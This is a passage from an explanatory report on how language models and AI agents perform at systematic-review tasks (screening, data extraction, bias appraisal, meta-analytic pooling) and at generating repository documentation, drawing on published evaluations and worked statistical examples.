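| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | 97 | 3 | 208 |
| Human researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% | 82 | 18 | 188 |

Someone has to read the full texts of the irrelevant records before rejecting them, which takes some time. Losing relevant records is more serious, because nobody looks at them again and their results are missing from the rest of the review. If the lost studies differ from those that remain, perhaps because they cover an unusual group of patients, the review's conclusion may change.

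Human reviewers make enough mistakes that any comparison with them depends heavily on which reviewers are chosen. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimated 13 percent risk that a single reviewer screening abstracts will wrongly exclude a relevant study. Elicit, a company that sells review software, reports that two people working together reach 98 percent sensitivity and 69 percent specificity on abstracts. In the example, such a pair would miss 2 of the 100 relevant records and keep 3,069 irrelevant ones. Otto-SR would miss slightly more relevant records than the pair but save a lot of reading. These figures come from different reviews, so the comparison is only rough.

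### Why accuracy is a misleading score

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of screening performance because nearly all the records are irrelevant. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) shows this using another team's published results for a physiotherapy review, in which 172 of about 4,500 records were relevant.

| Model | Relevant records found | Irrelevant records kept | Accuracy | Cost |
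|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 0 | 96.2% | 1,720 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 | 3 | 96.1% | 1,723 |
| Llama 3 Athene 70B | 47 | 82 | 95.4% | 1,332 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 281 | 91.8% | 1,181 |

The model with the highest accuracy rejected every record. The last column counts each relevant study rejected as ten errors and each irrelevant record kept as one. Llama 3.1 8B ranks first on this measure, although it still rejected more than half of the relevant studies. The ten-to-one ratio is a judgment, and Madeyski and colleagues think each team should set its own.

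They recommend reporting the share of relevant studies missed and ranking models by a weighted Matthews correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for perfect screening and about 0 for guessing, and the weighting increases the penalty for missing a relevant study. On a set of 9,695 software engineering articles, the most accurate model missed 63.3 percent of the relevant ones, while the model with the best weighted score missed 5.8 percent.

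Of the 29 evaluations of LLM screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined, only seven gave complete counts of right and wrong decisions, and four more gave enough information to reconstruct them. Evaluators sometimes leave out the records that a model fails to classify. In a real review, a person would check these records, so the researchers advise counting them as kept.

### How screening scores vary between reviews

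Sensitivity can be high when researchers repeatedly refine the prompts to prioritize it, as they did in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covers five reviews with 20 to 70 eligible studies each. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90 to 100 percent of the eligible studies and cut the reading by 62 to 97 percent. Qwen 2.5 saved more reading but kept only 77 to 89 percent of the eligible studies.

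OLIVER had less consistent results. Godhwani and Benrimoh tested several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, on two reviews. On the smaller one, with 821 abstracts, several models kept most of the 63 studies in the final review but also many irrelevant ones. On the larger one, with 7,741 abstracts and 71 studies in the final review, most models rejected irrelevant abstracts well but had trouble finding the relevant ones.

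The models' confidence scores also poorly predicted whether their decisions were right, so a team could not safely check only the low-confidence decisions. When a second model reviewed the first one's decisions, the confidence scores became much more reliable, but sensitivity improved only modestly. Godhwani and Benrimoh conclude that models can't yet reliably replace human screeners on complex questions.

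In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight (downloadable) models on their own review of 42,981 records. Their main score, F2, combines sensitivity and precision (the share of kept records that are relevant), with more weight on sensitivity. A prompt that asked about both inclusion and exclusion criteria raised F2 by 28.8 percent over a generic one. For full texts, adding a researcher's reasons and supporting quotations to the examples in the prompt raised the average from 0.55 to 0.63.

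The researchers then combined the votes of several models. With the most cautious settings, the combination found every relevant record in the test set and left about a tenth of the records for people to read. It then rejected 36,816 of the other 40,981 records. The researchers checked 500 of the rejected records by hand and found two relevant ones, an error rate of 0.4 percent.

If that rate holds for all the rejected records, the models discarded about 147 relevant ones, compared with 1,767 that people confirmed among those the models kept. The sensitivity would be about 92 percent instead of 100. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the number of relevant records discarded could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 500. A team that wants to know how many studies its model has missed therefore needs to check a large sample of the rejected records.

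### Extracting data

For data extraction, the model receives the full text of a study and a list of fields, such as the number of patients, the dose and the result in each group. It returns a value for each field. Evaluators compare these values with a reference that people have checked.

A wrong value may look normal in the finished table. For example, if a model enters a trial's standard error as its standard deviation, the trial will seem much more precise than it was, and the meta-analysis will give it too much weight.

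In the otto-SR study, the system extracted 93.1 percent of 4,495 data points correctly, and the human researchers extracted 79.7 percent correctly. The data points came from 495 studies, about nine per study. If errors were independent, otto-SR would get all nine right for 53 percent of studies, and the human researchers would for 13 percent. The real shares are likely higher because errors probably cluster in the difficult papers, but many studies would still need a correction whether otto-SR or people extracted the data.

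Fields with more than one acceptable answer are harder to extract. The models in SciLitBench identified the publication year with an accuracy of 0.97, but their labels for the computational approach a paper used had a Jaccard overlap of 0.37 with the researchers' labels. Jaccard overlap is the number of labels that appear on both lists divided by the total number of different labels across the two lists. For example, if a model lists A, B and C and a researcher lists B, C, D and E, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4.

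The strongest models recovered only 30 percent of the evaluation results and 25 percent of the limitations that the researchers had annotated. A paper's limitations contain many of the qualifiers that an overview needs, and if the model fails to extract them, telling it later to keep caveats cannot restore them. These percentages come from open-weight models and a single review, and Zabaleta and Lin did not have independent annotators check all the fields.

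### The otto-SR re-run of Cochrane reviews

Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analyses of 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous reviews of health research. The system screened 146,276 citations and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. Two people checked every discrepancy. In the updated meta-analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

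This is good evidence that a model can find studies that careful reviewers missed, although some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. The updated results also depended on people, who verified the system's screening and extraction before the data were pooled.

Cao's 2026 conference abstract describes otto-SR's performance as "superhuman" and says the re-run took two days, compared with about 12 work-years for traditional methods. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* notes that the 12 work-years assume one year per review. That year covers a whole review, but otto-SR automates only some of the steps. Whether the performance is "superhuman" also depends on the comparison group, because the human researchers' sensitivity was 81.7 percent, well below the 98 percent that Elicit gives for pairs of reviewers.

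Justin Clark, a researcher at Bond University, made a similar objection in *Nature*'s 2025 report on otto-SR, saying that the system did only two of a review's big tasks. It did not design the review, search for studies, assess bias, analyze the data or write up the results, he said. Cao and colleagues have since tested otto-SR on bias assessment. Independent testing is difficult because the developers had not released the tool to the public as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. The librarian who compiled that page could not assess the system for this reason.

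### Appraising bias

Reviewers also have to judge whether the way a trial was run could have distorted its result. For randomized trials, they normally use RoB 2, a tool that covers five kinds of bias. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of ChatGPT with Cochrane authors, reports that applying the tool often takes more than two hours per study. A model receives the trial report and the tool's questions, and returns a judgment on each kind of bias. If it rates a badly run trial as sound, readers will put too much trust in the result.

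These judgments are hard to score because experienced reviewers often disagree about them, and their agreement on RoB 2 can be only slightly better than chance. Otto-SR's agreement with the reference judgments, measured by Gwet's AC2 (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.98 for RoB 2 and 0.74 for QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. When most studies receive the same rating, AC2 can be high while the more common kappa statistic is low, so the 0.98 should not be compared with kappa values from other studies.

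A reviewer also has to notice when a report lacks the information needed to judge bias. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using a standard checklist of what a trial report should contain. Two experts rated each of 150 trial reports on 37 items, and a third settled disagreements. Sixteen models read the same reports and listed the items that were inadequately reported or did not apply.

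The best models had F1 scores of almost 0.89 out of 1 on adequately reported items, but the best score on missing or inadequate items was 0.385, from GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 80.6 percent of all items, but a program that marked every item as adequate would have been right on about 70 percent.

Many models took a description of how a random sequence of treatments was generated as evidence that the next treatment was hidden from the person enrolling patients. Without this second safeguard, that person might steer a sicker patient away from the next treatment. The sequence was not hidden, or not hidden adequately, in 62 percent of the reports.

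The models' most frequent mistake was treating missing information as not applicable. When a report mentioned no changes to the trial's methods, models tended to judge the item irrelevant, while the experts counted the omission as a reporting failure. The experts' rule is strict, since a trial with no changes has little to report. The output format may also have hurt the models' performance, because any item they left off their lists counted as adequate. Asking about each item separately might have helped, as it did in the lawsuit study, but He and colleagues did not test this.

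### What Cochrane and its partners require

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position on AI in reviews (Flemyng and colleagues). Anyone who publishes a review with these organizations may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigor or integrity, and they remain responsible for the result. They should plan the use of AI in the protocol and keep it under human oversight.

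Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, including decisions about eligibility, data extraction and ratings of bias. They should report the tool, its version, the date, what they used it for, the evidence that it suits their review, its limitations, and any interest they have in it. Where practical, they should also publish prompts and outputs. They generally don't have to declare help with spelling or grammar.

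The position builds on the Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations, and authors should follow the latest version. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a software vendor's guide, summarizes a version from April 2026. Separate guidance on reporting AI use is in preparation for PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for reviews, according to Moher (2026).

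The joint position encourages using AI as a second screener in rapid reviews where only one person reads the abstracts. Suppose that person misses 13 percent of relevant studies and a model misses 10 percent. If the team keeps every record that either selects, and their mistakes are independent, it will lose 1.3 percent of relevant studies. The real loss would probably be larger, since a vague abstract may lead both to miss the same study.

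The position sets no minimum sensitivity, so each team has to decide what is good enough and prove it. Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, told The New Republic that the RAISE guidance covers what to do but not how to do it (*How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*). Flemyng told the magazine that there is too little evidence for a blanket roll-out of any of these tools. Cochrane is preparing a study, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, to compare AI tools with standard human work on screening and extraction. The study also aims to establish accuracy thresholds, according to slides from a National Academies event.

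## From single study results to a pooled conclusion

After extracting its data, a review team has a table with one row per study and must still work out what the results mean together. The combined results may support a finding that none of the studies reported.

### Three trials and one pooled effect

Suppose three small trials test the same blood-pressure drug. Each reports an effect, which is the difference in blood pressure between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, measured in standard deviations. A negative effect means that blood pressure was lower on the drug. Each trial also reports a standard error, a measure of how much the effect could vary by chance. By convention, researchers call an effect statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

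| | Effect | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error (z) | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | −0.30 | 0.20 | −1.50 | 25.0 | 25% |
| Trial B | −0.25 | 0.18 | −1.39 | 30.9 | 31% |
| Trial C | −0.20 | 0.15 | −1.33 | 44.4 | 44% |
| Pooled | −0.24 | 0.10 | −2.41 | 100.3 | 100% |

No trial is significant alone, but the pooled effect is. The method is inverse-variance weighting, in which each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so that precise trials count for more. The pooled effect is the weighted average:

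pooled effect = (25.0 × −0.30 + 30.9 × −0.25 + 44.4 × −0.20) ÷ 100.3 = −0.24

Its standard error is 1 ÷ √100.3, or 0.10. This is smaller than any single trial's because chance errors partly cancel out.

Suppose a model summarizes each of the three trial reports in one sentence, and each time correctly writes "The drug had no significant effect on blood pressure." A model that merges these summaries will probably write that three trials found no significant effect. That is also true, but most readers will conclude that the drug doesn't work. Nobody can calculate the pooled result from the summaries, because they leave out the numbers it depends on.

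Three effects and three standard errors are enough to calculate the pooled result, and they take up little space. The SPD-RAG system's instruction to preserve exact numbers would cover them, but a model or program would still have to do the calculation.

### Counting studies for and against

Vote counting is reviewers' term for comparing the number of studies that found an effect with the number that didn't. In the example, none of the three studies found an effect, so the count goes against the drug.

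More trials don't solve the problem. If the true effect is −0.24 and each of ten trials has a standard error of 0.18, each trial has about a 27 percent chance of a significant result. Most of the ten would be significant only about 3 percent of the time, while the pooled result would be significant about 99 percent of the time. Adding more trials of this size makes a majority vote for the drug even less likely.

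Vote counting also treats large and small trials alike. A trial with a standard error of 0.05 has a weight of 400, while nine trials with standard errors of 0.20 have a combined weight of 225. The large trial should therefore have 64 percent of the weight in the average, but if the small trials all have a different result, the vote is nine to one against it.

Counting the direction of each effect works better in the three-trial example, because all three trials favor the drug. But three trials of a useless drug would all point the same way a quarter of the time, and the count doesn't show how large the effect is. A model that merges prose summaries may be able to do little more than count, because the summaries often give each study's conclusion without its standard error.

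### Heterogeneity, study quality and certainty

A pooled effect can also hide disagreement. Suppose the three trials had found effects of −0.90, −0.50 and +0.31, with the same standard errors. The pooled effect would still be −0.24 with a standard error of 0.10, although one trial now suggests that the drug raises blood pressure.

Statisticians call such variation heterogeneity. To measure it, they square each trial's distance from the pooled effect, multiply by the trial's weight and add up the results to get Q. They then calculate I², the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain:

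I² = (Q − number of trials + 1) ÷ Q, or zero if this is negative

I² is zero for the original trials and 92 percent for the new ones. A random-effects model estimates the variance in true effects between trials, τ², and adds it to each trial's squared standard error. For the new trials, the DerSimonian–Laird method, a common way to estimate τ², gives a pooled effect of −0.35 with a standard error of 0.37, which is far from significant. The pooled result for the original trials stays the same. A reviewer would then look for a reason why the new trials disagree, such as a different dose in the third trial.

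Pooling doesn't remove bias. If all three original trials overstated the benefit by 0.10, perhaps because patients knew which treatment they had received, the pooled effect would overstate it by 0.10 too. The correct figure would be −0.14, which is not significant.

Cochrane reviewers rate the certainty of each pooled result as high, moderate, low or very low, using a system called GRADE. They lower the rating for problems such as biased trials, unexplained disagreement between trials or imprecise results. Because the rating applies to all the evidence on an outcome, a language model can't find it in any single trial report.

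The number of trials behind a conclusion doesn't determine its certainty rating. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Two doses of one vaccine reduced cases by 64 percent at two years, a result rated moderate certainty and based on two trials with 168,540 participants. At five years the reduction was 80 percent, rated high certainty and based on one trial with 54,519 participants.

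### Whether conclusions follow the evidence

One way to test whether a model synthesizes its sources is to change them and see whether its conclusion changes too. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 and a range of older summarization models in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*

They began with film reviews, where the summary should reflect the share of critics who liked the film. GPT-4's summaries had a correlation of 0.90 with that share, compared with 0.84 for summaries written by people. When the researchers then deleted some of the positive or negative reviews of films that had divided critics, GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.68. Across models, the summaries tended to jump between praise and criticism instead of following small changes in the mix of reviews.

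For clinical trials, the researchers took 139 Cochrane reviews with conflicting evidence and removed trials so that the pooled result should change from significant to non-significant, or the reverse. GPT-4's conclusions matched the new result 53 percent of the time. With unaltered reviews, they matched the original result 64 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the models may have memorized the original conclusions, or that removing the strongest studies made the task harder.

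These percentages are rough because the program that classified the conclusions agreed with the pooled statistics for only 69 percent of the summaries written by people. Always answering "no significant effect" would have been right about as often, because only 31 percent of the reviews reported a significant effect. The order of the trials, which does not change a pooled effect, also affected the models' conclusions, although less for GPT-4 than for most models.

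Polzak and colleagues ran a larger test of whether models reach the reviewers' conclusions from the same studies. They gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, with about two thirds of the studies provided only as abstracts. They then asked 284 questions, such as whether a heart procedure prevents more strokes than medication. The possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4 percent correct, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4 percent.

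The most relevant result is that DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when every study on its own supported the review's answer, but 41 percent of the time when none did, as in the three-trial example.

Part of this gap comes from the method, because DeepSeek V3 also decided what each study showed when read alone. The easy group therefore consists of questions it could answer correctly from any one of the studies. The 41 percent is still about twice the rate expected from guessing among five answers. This suggests that the model sometimes combined the studies successfully, though it may have remembered some of the reviews, which dated from 2014 to 2024.

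Asking the models to consider each study's design, population and level of evidence did not remove the pattern. Accuracy fell as the input grew longer, and models with more than 70 billion parameters gained little from their extra size. All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

### When the model also has to find the studies

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, gave AI agents the questions from 268 Cochrane reviews, chosen because they were published after the main models' training data ended, and let the agents search the web. In the strictest condition, a filter blocked the review itself, pages that mentioned Cochrane, and search results published after the review.

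A program split each agent's conclusion into single facts, and an LLM judge compared them with the review. Precision is the share of facts that the review supports, multiplied by 1 minus the share it contradicts. If a conclusion has ten facts, and the review supports six and contradicts one, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Recall is the share of facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the agent included. If recall is 0.40, the combined F1 score is 0.46.

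| Model | F1 from memory, no search | F1 with filtered search | F1 with unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.337 | 0.508 |

The three general models did about as well from memory as with filtered search, so access to the primary studies seems to have helped little. Every system scored higher when it could also find the finished review, and o3-deep-research gained the most of the four in the table. Much of what looked like skill at synthesis was therefore the ability to find and repeat the review's conclusion.

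Depending on the system, 45 to 84 percent of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Of the 20 logs the researchers inspected, 18 showed failures of synthesis and 6 showed errors in finding or choosing sources. Some agents overstated "very uncertain" evidence, and others invented effect sizes that were not in any source they retrieved. Finding the review didn't guarantee a correct answer. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, had unrestricted access and scored 0.522, and about half of its conclusions contradicted the review on at least one fact.

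A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.411 with filtered search, so the agents are improving. The scores may understate the agents' ability, because a true fact counts against precision if it isn't in the review. Two doctors who labeled facts for precision agreed only 69 percent of the time. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95, but no independent human team took the same test, so it is unclear what a good human score would be.

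*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses with a fixed collection of 140,585 article records. It tested 12 combinations of model, search method and workflow on 86 published meta-analyses. The resulting reports had the right overall direction (positive, negative or mixed) in 51 to 62 percent of cases and covered 27 to 36 percent of the key findings.

Better search did not clearly help. A search program trained for the task found 84 percent of the relevant articles in its first 100 results, compared with 65 percent for a keyword search. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reports had the right direction in 51 percent of cases with the trained program and 59 percent with the keyword search. That difference is only seven reviews and may be due to chance.

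In another test, GPT-5.4 received only articles that the original reviewers had included, and it listed 48 percent of them as included. The systems could not always have reached the reviewers' conclusion, because they worked mostly from titles and abstracts and the collection contained about two thirds of the studies each review had listed. Xie and colleagues scored the written conclusions and did not test whether the systems could calculate a pooled effect.

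### What happens when sources disagree

Suppose nine trials of a drug find no liver damage and a tenth, in heavy drinkers, finds some. If the first merge produces "Trials found no liver damage," nothing in that summary shows later merges that the results conflicted. The model may have been right to discount the tenth trial, for example if it was badly run, but readers can't judge that decision if the overview doesn't mention it.

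*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which summaries favored the majority view and suggested a consensus that did not exist. Its own experiments combined reviews instead of clinical trials, with more mixed results. GPT-5 and some other strong models could describe disagreement reasonably well when they combined the reviews and wrote the summary in one step, but results varied widely between models. When the researchers merged the views in a separate step before the model wrote the summary, weaker models did about as well as stronger ones.

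Sources can also conflict so much that the right answer is "uncertain." In Polzak and colleagues' test, models did worst on questions with this answer and often chose a more definite one. This resembles the added certainty in summaries of single studies, but here the uncertainty may come from the combination of studies, so a model could keep every hedge from the individual studies and still miss the overall uncertainty.

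DeYoung and colleagues tried to make models' summaries reflect the balance of evidence. The model writes five different summaries, and a program picks one whose conclusion matches the expected result, or gives no answer if none does. For film reviews, this improved the match with critics' opinions. For trials, however, the program took the expected result from a majority vote of the individual studies. In the three-trial example, it would have looked for a summary reporting no effect. The method also gave no answer for some reviews, including over a third of those summarized with Pegasus, an older model.

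### Giving the model a hierarchy

Sorting studies by topic before summarizing them might help a model identify which results belong together. Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025) tested this on 30 Cochrane topics in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*. The models received one-sentence claims from the studies, either as a plain list or sorted under headings and subheadings. The source dataset has about 25 studies per review. In a third version, Mistral 7B used hierarchical merging, working upward from the subheadings.

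Sorting the claims didn't significantly change experts' overall preference for summaries by GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, benefited more, mostly from the upward merging. Experts preferred its merged summaries to randomly chosen alternatives 58 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for its plain-list summaries.

The preferred summaries were not more accurate. Experts rated Mistral's summaries from 1 to 5 against the abstracts of the original studies.

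| Input for Mistral 7B | Average words in summary | Coverage | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 515 | 3.86 | 3.18 |
| Headings by a model | 354 | 3.25 | 2.62 |
| Headings by experts | 301 | 3.81 | 3.27 |
| Headings by experts, merged upward | 252 | 3.51 | 2.70 |

Model-written headings seem to have made the summaries worse, while expert-written headings shortened them with little or no loss. These differences are uncertain, with standard errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The plain list also produced the longest summaries, which had more room to cover each study.

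The ratings also show how a summary can score better by repeating the results of single studies than by pooling them. The abstracts of the Cochrane reviews scored only 3.07 for coverage and 2.30 for factuality, below every model summary in the test. Experts had judged whether each summary accurately included the main claim of each of ten single studies, but a pooled conclusion can be correct and still differ from all ten claims. In the three-trial example, experts would probably rate "The drug lowers blood pressure" poorly against each trial and "The drug had no significant effect" well.

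### Leaving the arithmetic to code

The systems in the tests above mostly pooled results by having a model read the studies and write what they showed together. Models can instead extract the numbers and let ordinary code combine them. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*. Its agents write a protocol, search for studies, decide which are eligible and extract the results. Another agent checks every extracted number against its source paper and corrects or removes those it can't confirm. Code then converts the results to a common scale and pools them with a random-effects model.

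The detailed test repeated a human meta-analysis on whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than other messages, usually written by people. Two members of the AutoSynthesis team had also worked on the human meta-analysis. Effects are given in Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and positive values favor the language models.

| | Human meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
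|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect estimates | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled effect | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |

Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two results as broadly similar because they differ by 0.12, and an earlier project on reanalyzing studies accepted differences of up to 0.20. That standard is too loose here because any result from −0.18 to 0.22 would meet it, and the two ends of that range support opposite conclusions. The human meta-analysis found no significant difference between the messages, while AutoSynthesis found the language models significantly more persuasive.

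The two analyses used different evidence, so the arithmetic probably wasn't the cause. AutoSynthesis included five of the seven original studies and three others. One of the three was newer than the human search, one was a preprint from a source the human team had not searched, and one measured which messages people preferred instead of whether the messages persuaded them. For the seven effects that could be matched, the two analyses' values correlated at 0.69.

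The pooled figure also hides differences between topics. AutoSynthesis found an effect of 0.33 for general persuasion, 0.18 for politics and −0.02 for health. An overview that gave only the pooled figure would mislead someone planning a health campaign. The program reports the separate figures automatically, but whoever writes the overview has to include them.

Code can still produce a precise but wrong answer from a single bad input. If a model had extracted trial C's effect as +0.20 instead of −0.20, the pooled effect in the first example would have been −0.06, and the benefit would have disappeared. This is why the AutoSynthesis protocol specifies in advance what a positive effect means. A reviewer can find the mistake by checking the table of extracted values, correct it and rerun the calculation. When a model pools results in prose, there may be no such table, and rerunning the model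 may change other parts of the text.

None of these studies ran both approaches on the same trials, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The otto-SR team also pooled extracted numbers statistically, but only after people had verified them. AutoSynthesis ran without that check, took about half an hour and cost around $1.50.

Code can only pool results that come with usable numbers. AutoSynthesis classified 19 studies as eligible, but 11 of them contributed nothing to the pooled effect because the papers lacked the necessary numbers or the system could not extract them. The overview would have to describe any relevant findings from those papers in prose.

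## From code files to an account of the architecture

AutoSynthesis leaves the arithmetic of a meta-analysis to ordinary code. Software documentation allows a similar division of labor, because a program can extract many facts about how the parts of a codebase connect before a language model writes anything.

### The dependency graph

A parser reads each source file and lists its functions and classes, along with the calls, imports and inheritance between them. These form a dependency graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A depends on B. Hoang and colleagues' CodeWiki, a system that writes a manual for a whole repository, starts by building such a graph. It reduces all these connections to a single "depends on" relation so that the same method works in seven programming languages.

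The graph can preserve connections that prose summaries lose. In the earlier example, a model shortened "The billing service relies on the login service to check permissions" until the overview described two independent checks. If the billing code calls the login code directly, the graph has an arrow between them, which is still available at the last merge because it comes from the source code instead of an earlier summary. Even if thirty module summaries all omitted the same unreliable database, the graph would still show thirty arrows pointing to it.

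The graph doesn't show why one component calls another or that the database is unreliable. A model has to get this information from the code or from someone's notes. A parser can also miss connections that exist only while the program runs, such as messages between services on a network.

### Grouping files by similarity

HGEN, an early system presented in *Supporting Software Maintenance with Dynamically Generated Document Hierarchies* (Dearstyne, Rodriguez and Cleland-Huang, 2024), grouped source files by the similarity of their descriptions. Claude 2.0 first summarized each file. Five clustering algorithms then proposed groups, and the program discarded any group with five or more files because the model tended to miss details in groups that large. The model wrote higher-level documents, such as design descriptions, for each remaining group, and the process repeated to produce the next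 layer.

One developer from each of three projects compared the results with the project's own documentation. HGEN covered 84 to 100 percent of the concepts in that documentation, while a simpler method with the same model covered 6 to 50 percent. HGEN also wrote much more, producing 38 documents for a drone-control project where the simpler method produced 11. Two of the three developers still preferred their own documentation.

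HGEN again used similarity to link each document to the lower-level ones it seemed to describe. The developers judged only 54 and 56 percent of these links correct in two of the projects, and 81 percent in the third. In a later trial with companies, one user found that the documentation mentioned an external tool that the code did not implement.

### How CodeWiki builds a manual

CodeWiki starts from the components that no other component depends on, such as the main program and the public interfaces. It divides the code beneath them into a tree of modules, based on dependencies and subject. To handle large repositories, it does this using the components' identifiers but not their code, so a badly named component might end up in the wrong module.

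Modules at the bottom of the tree are meant to hold at most 32,768 tokens each. At about ten tokens per line, a repository of 1.4 million lines would need more than 400 of them. The agent documenting each module has access to its source code, the module tree and a tool for following dependencies into other modules. If a module is too complex or covers unrelated functions, the agent can split it and delegate the parts to other agents, up to three levels deep. When the agent reaches a component in another module, it adds a cross-reference instead of describing the component again.

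For a parent module, the model is given the child modules' documentation, the module tree and the dependency graph, but not the source code. It is told to look for architectural patterns and interactions between features, and it writes an overview, summaries of the main features, a usage guide and diagrams. If the child documents omit a dependency, the model can still find it in the graph, but it has no way to recover an omitted warning. Hoang and colleagues did not test CodeWiki without the graph, so it is unclear how much the graph improves the manuals.

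### Scoring manuals with a rubric

Hoang and colleagues built a benchmark called CodeWikiBench to compare such manuals. Three models each read a project's official documentation and write a rubric, a tree of topics that a manual should cover. The system then combines the three rubrics into one. Its lowest level lists specific requirements, such as a parser for documents with complex layouts.

Three LLM judges search the manual for each requirement and decide whether it is adequately covered. The requirement's score is the share of judges that accept it. Each topic's score is a weighted average of the scores below it:

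topic score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose all three judges accept a requirement with a weight of 3, and only one accepts a second requirement with a weight of 1. The topic's score is (3 × 1 + 1 × ⅓) ÷ 4, or 0.83.

The table shows the scores, out of 100, for CodeWiki and DeepWiki, a commercial system.

| Project | Main language | Lines of code | CodeWiki | DeepWiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
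| OpenHands | Python | 229,909 | 82.5 | 73.0 |
| Svelte | JavaScript | 124,576 | 72.0 | 68.5 |
| Puppeteer | TypeScript | 136,302 | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| ML-Agents | C# | 86,106 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Logstash | Java | 117,485 | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| Wazuh | C | 1,446,730 | 64.2 | 68.7 |
| Electron | C++ | 184,234 | 42.3 | 44.1 |
| Average | | | 68.8 | 64.1 |

Two open-source systems averaged 47.1 and 50.1. CodeWiki's average lead over DeepWiki is 4.7 points, but it would be 2.4 without Puppeteer. Hoang and colleagues attribute the low scores on C and C++ to features such as pointers and manual memory management. With one project per language, the effect of the language is hard to separate from the effects of the project's other characteristics.

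A high score shows that the manual covers most of the topics the project's developers chose to document. The score is useful for comparing tools, but it doesn't show that the manual is accurate. The judges receive the manual and the rubric without the source code, so a manual can get credit for a feature it describes wrongly. It also gets no credit for explaining a weakness that the official documentation leaves out. The rubrics are uncertain too, since those written by different models were only about 74 percent similar in content, and people have not checked them thoroughly.

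Hoang and colleagues also asked three people to judge manuals for three of the projects, and the raters preferred CodeWiki's in 7 of 9 cases. CodeWiki had the higher automatic score on all three projects, so the comparison can't show whether people would prefer DeepWiki's manuals where DeepWiki scored higher.

### Accuracy against the source code

In *Remember Your Trace*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked documentation from several systems against the code of 20 Python repositories. An LLM judge measured consistency, the share of claims that the code supports, and relevance, the share of the content that is about the code. Truthfulness is the product of the two. The judge scored helpfulness separately. All scores are out of 1.

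| System and model | Consistency | Relevance | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeWiki, Qwen3-Coder | 0.906 | 0.852 | 0.772 | 0.628 |
| CodeWiki, GPT-5-mini | 0.847 | 0.771 | 0.653 | 0.708 |
| DeepWiki | 0.815 | 0.935 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| MemDocAgent, GPT-5-mini | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.952 | 0.800 |

MemDocAgent is Bae and colleagues' own system. The two CodeWiki rows differ in the model used, and the manuals written with GPT-5-mini were more helpful and covered more of the code but were less truthful. With a rubric that measures only coverage, the change of model might have looked like an improvement.

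The judge may have been too strict with high-level manuals. *DocPrism* (2025) reports that models given a plain prompt flag over 90 percent of functions as inconsistent with their documentation, largely because they treat a summary's normal lack of detail as a fault. It conservatively estimates that 11 percent of code-documentation pairs contain a real error.

Bae and colleagues also used a test that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. They removed the body of a function, had a model rewrite it from the documentation, and ran the project's tests, with 564 test cases. With MemDocAgent's documentation, written by Qwen3-Coder, the new code passed on the first attempt in 46 percent of cases. Results improved when the model also received documents for the surrounding module and the whole repository, which suggests that these higher-level documents contained useful information.

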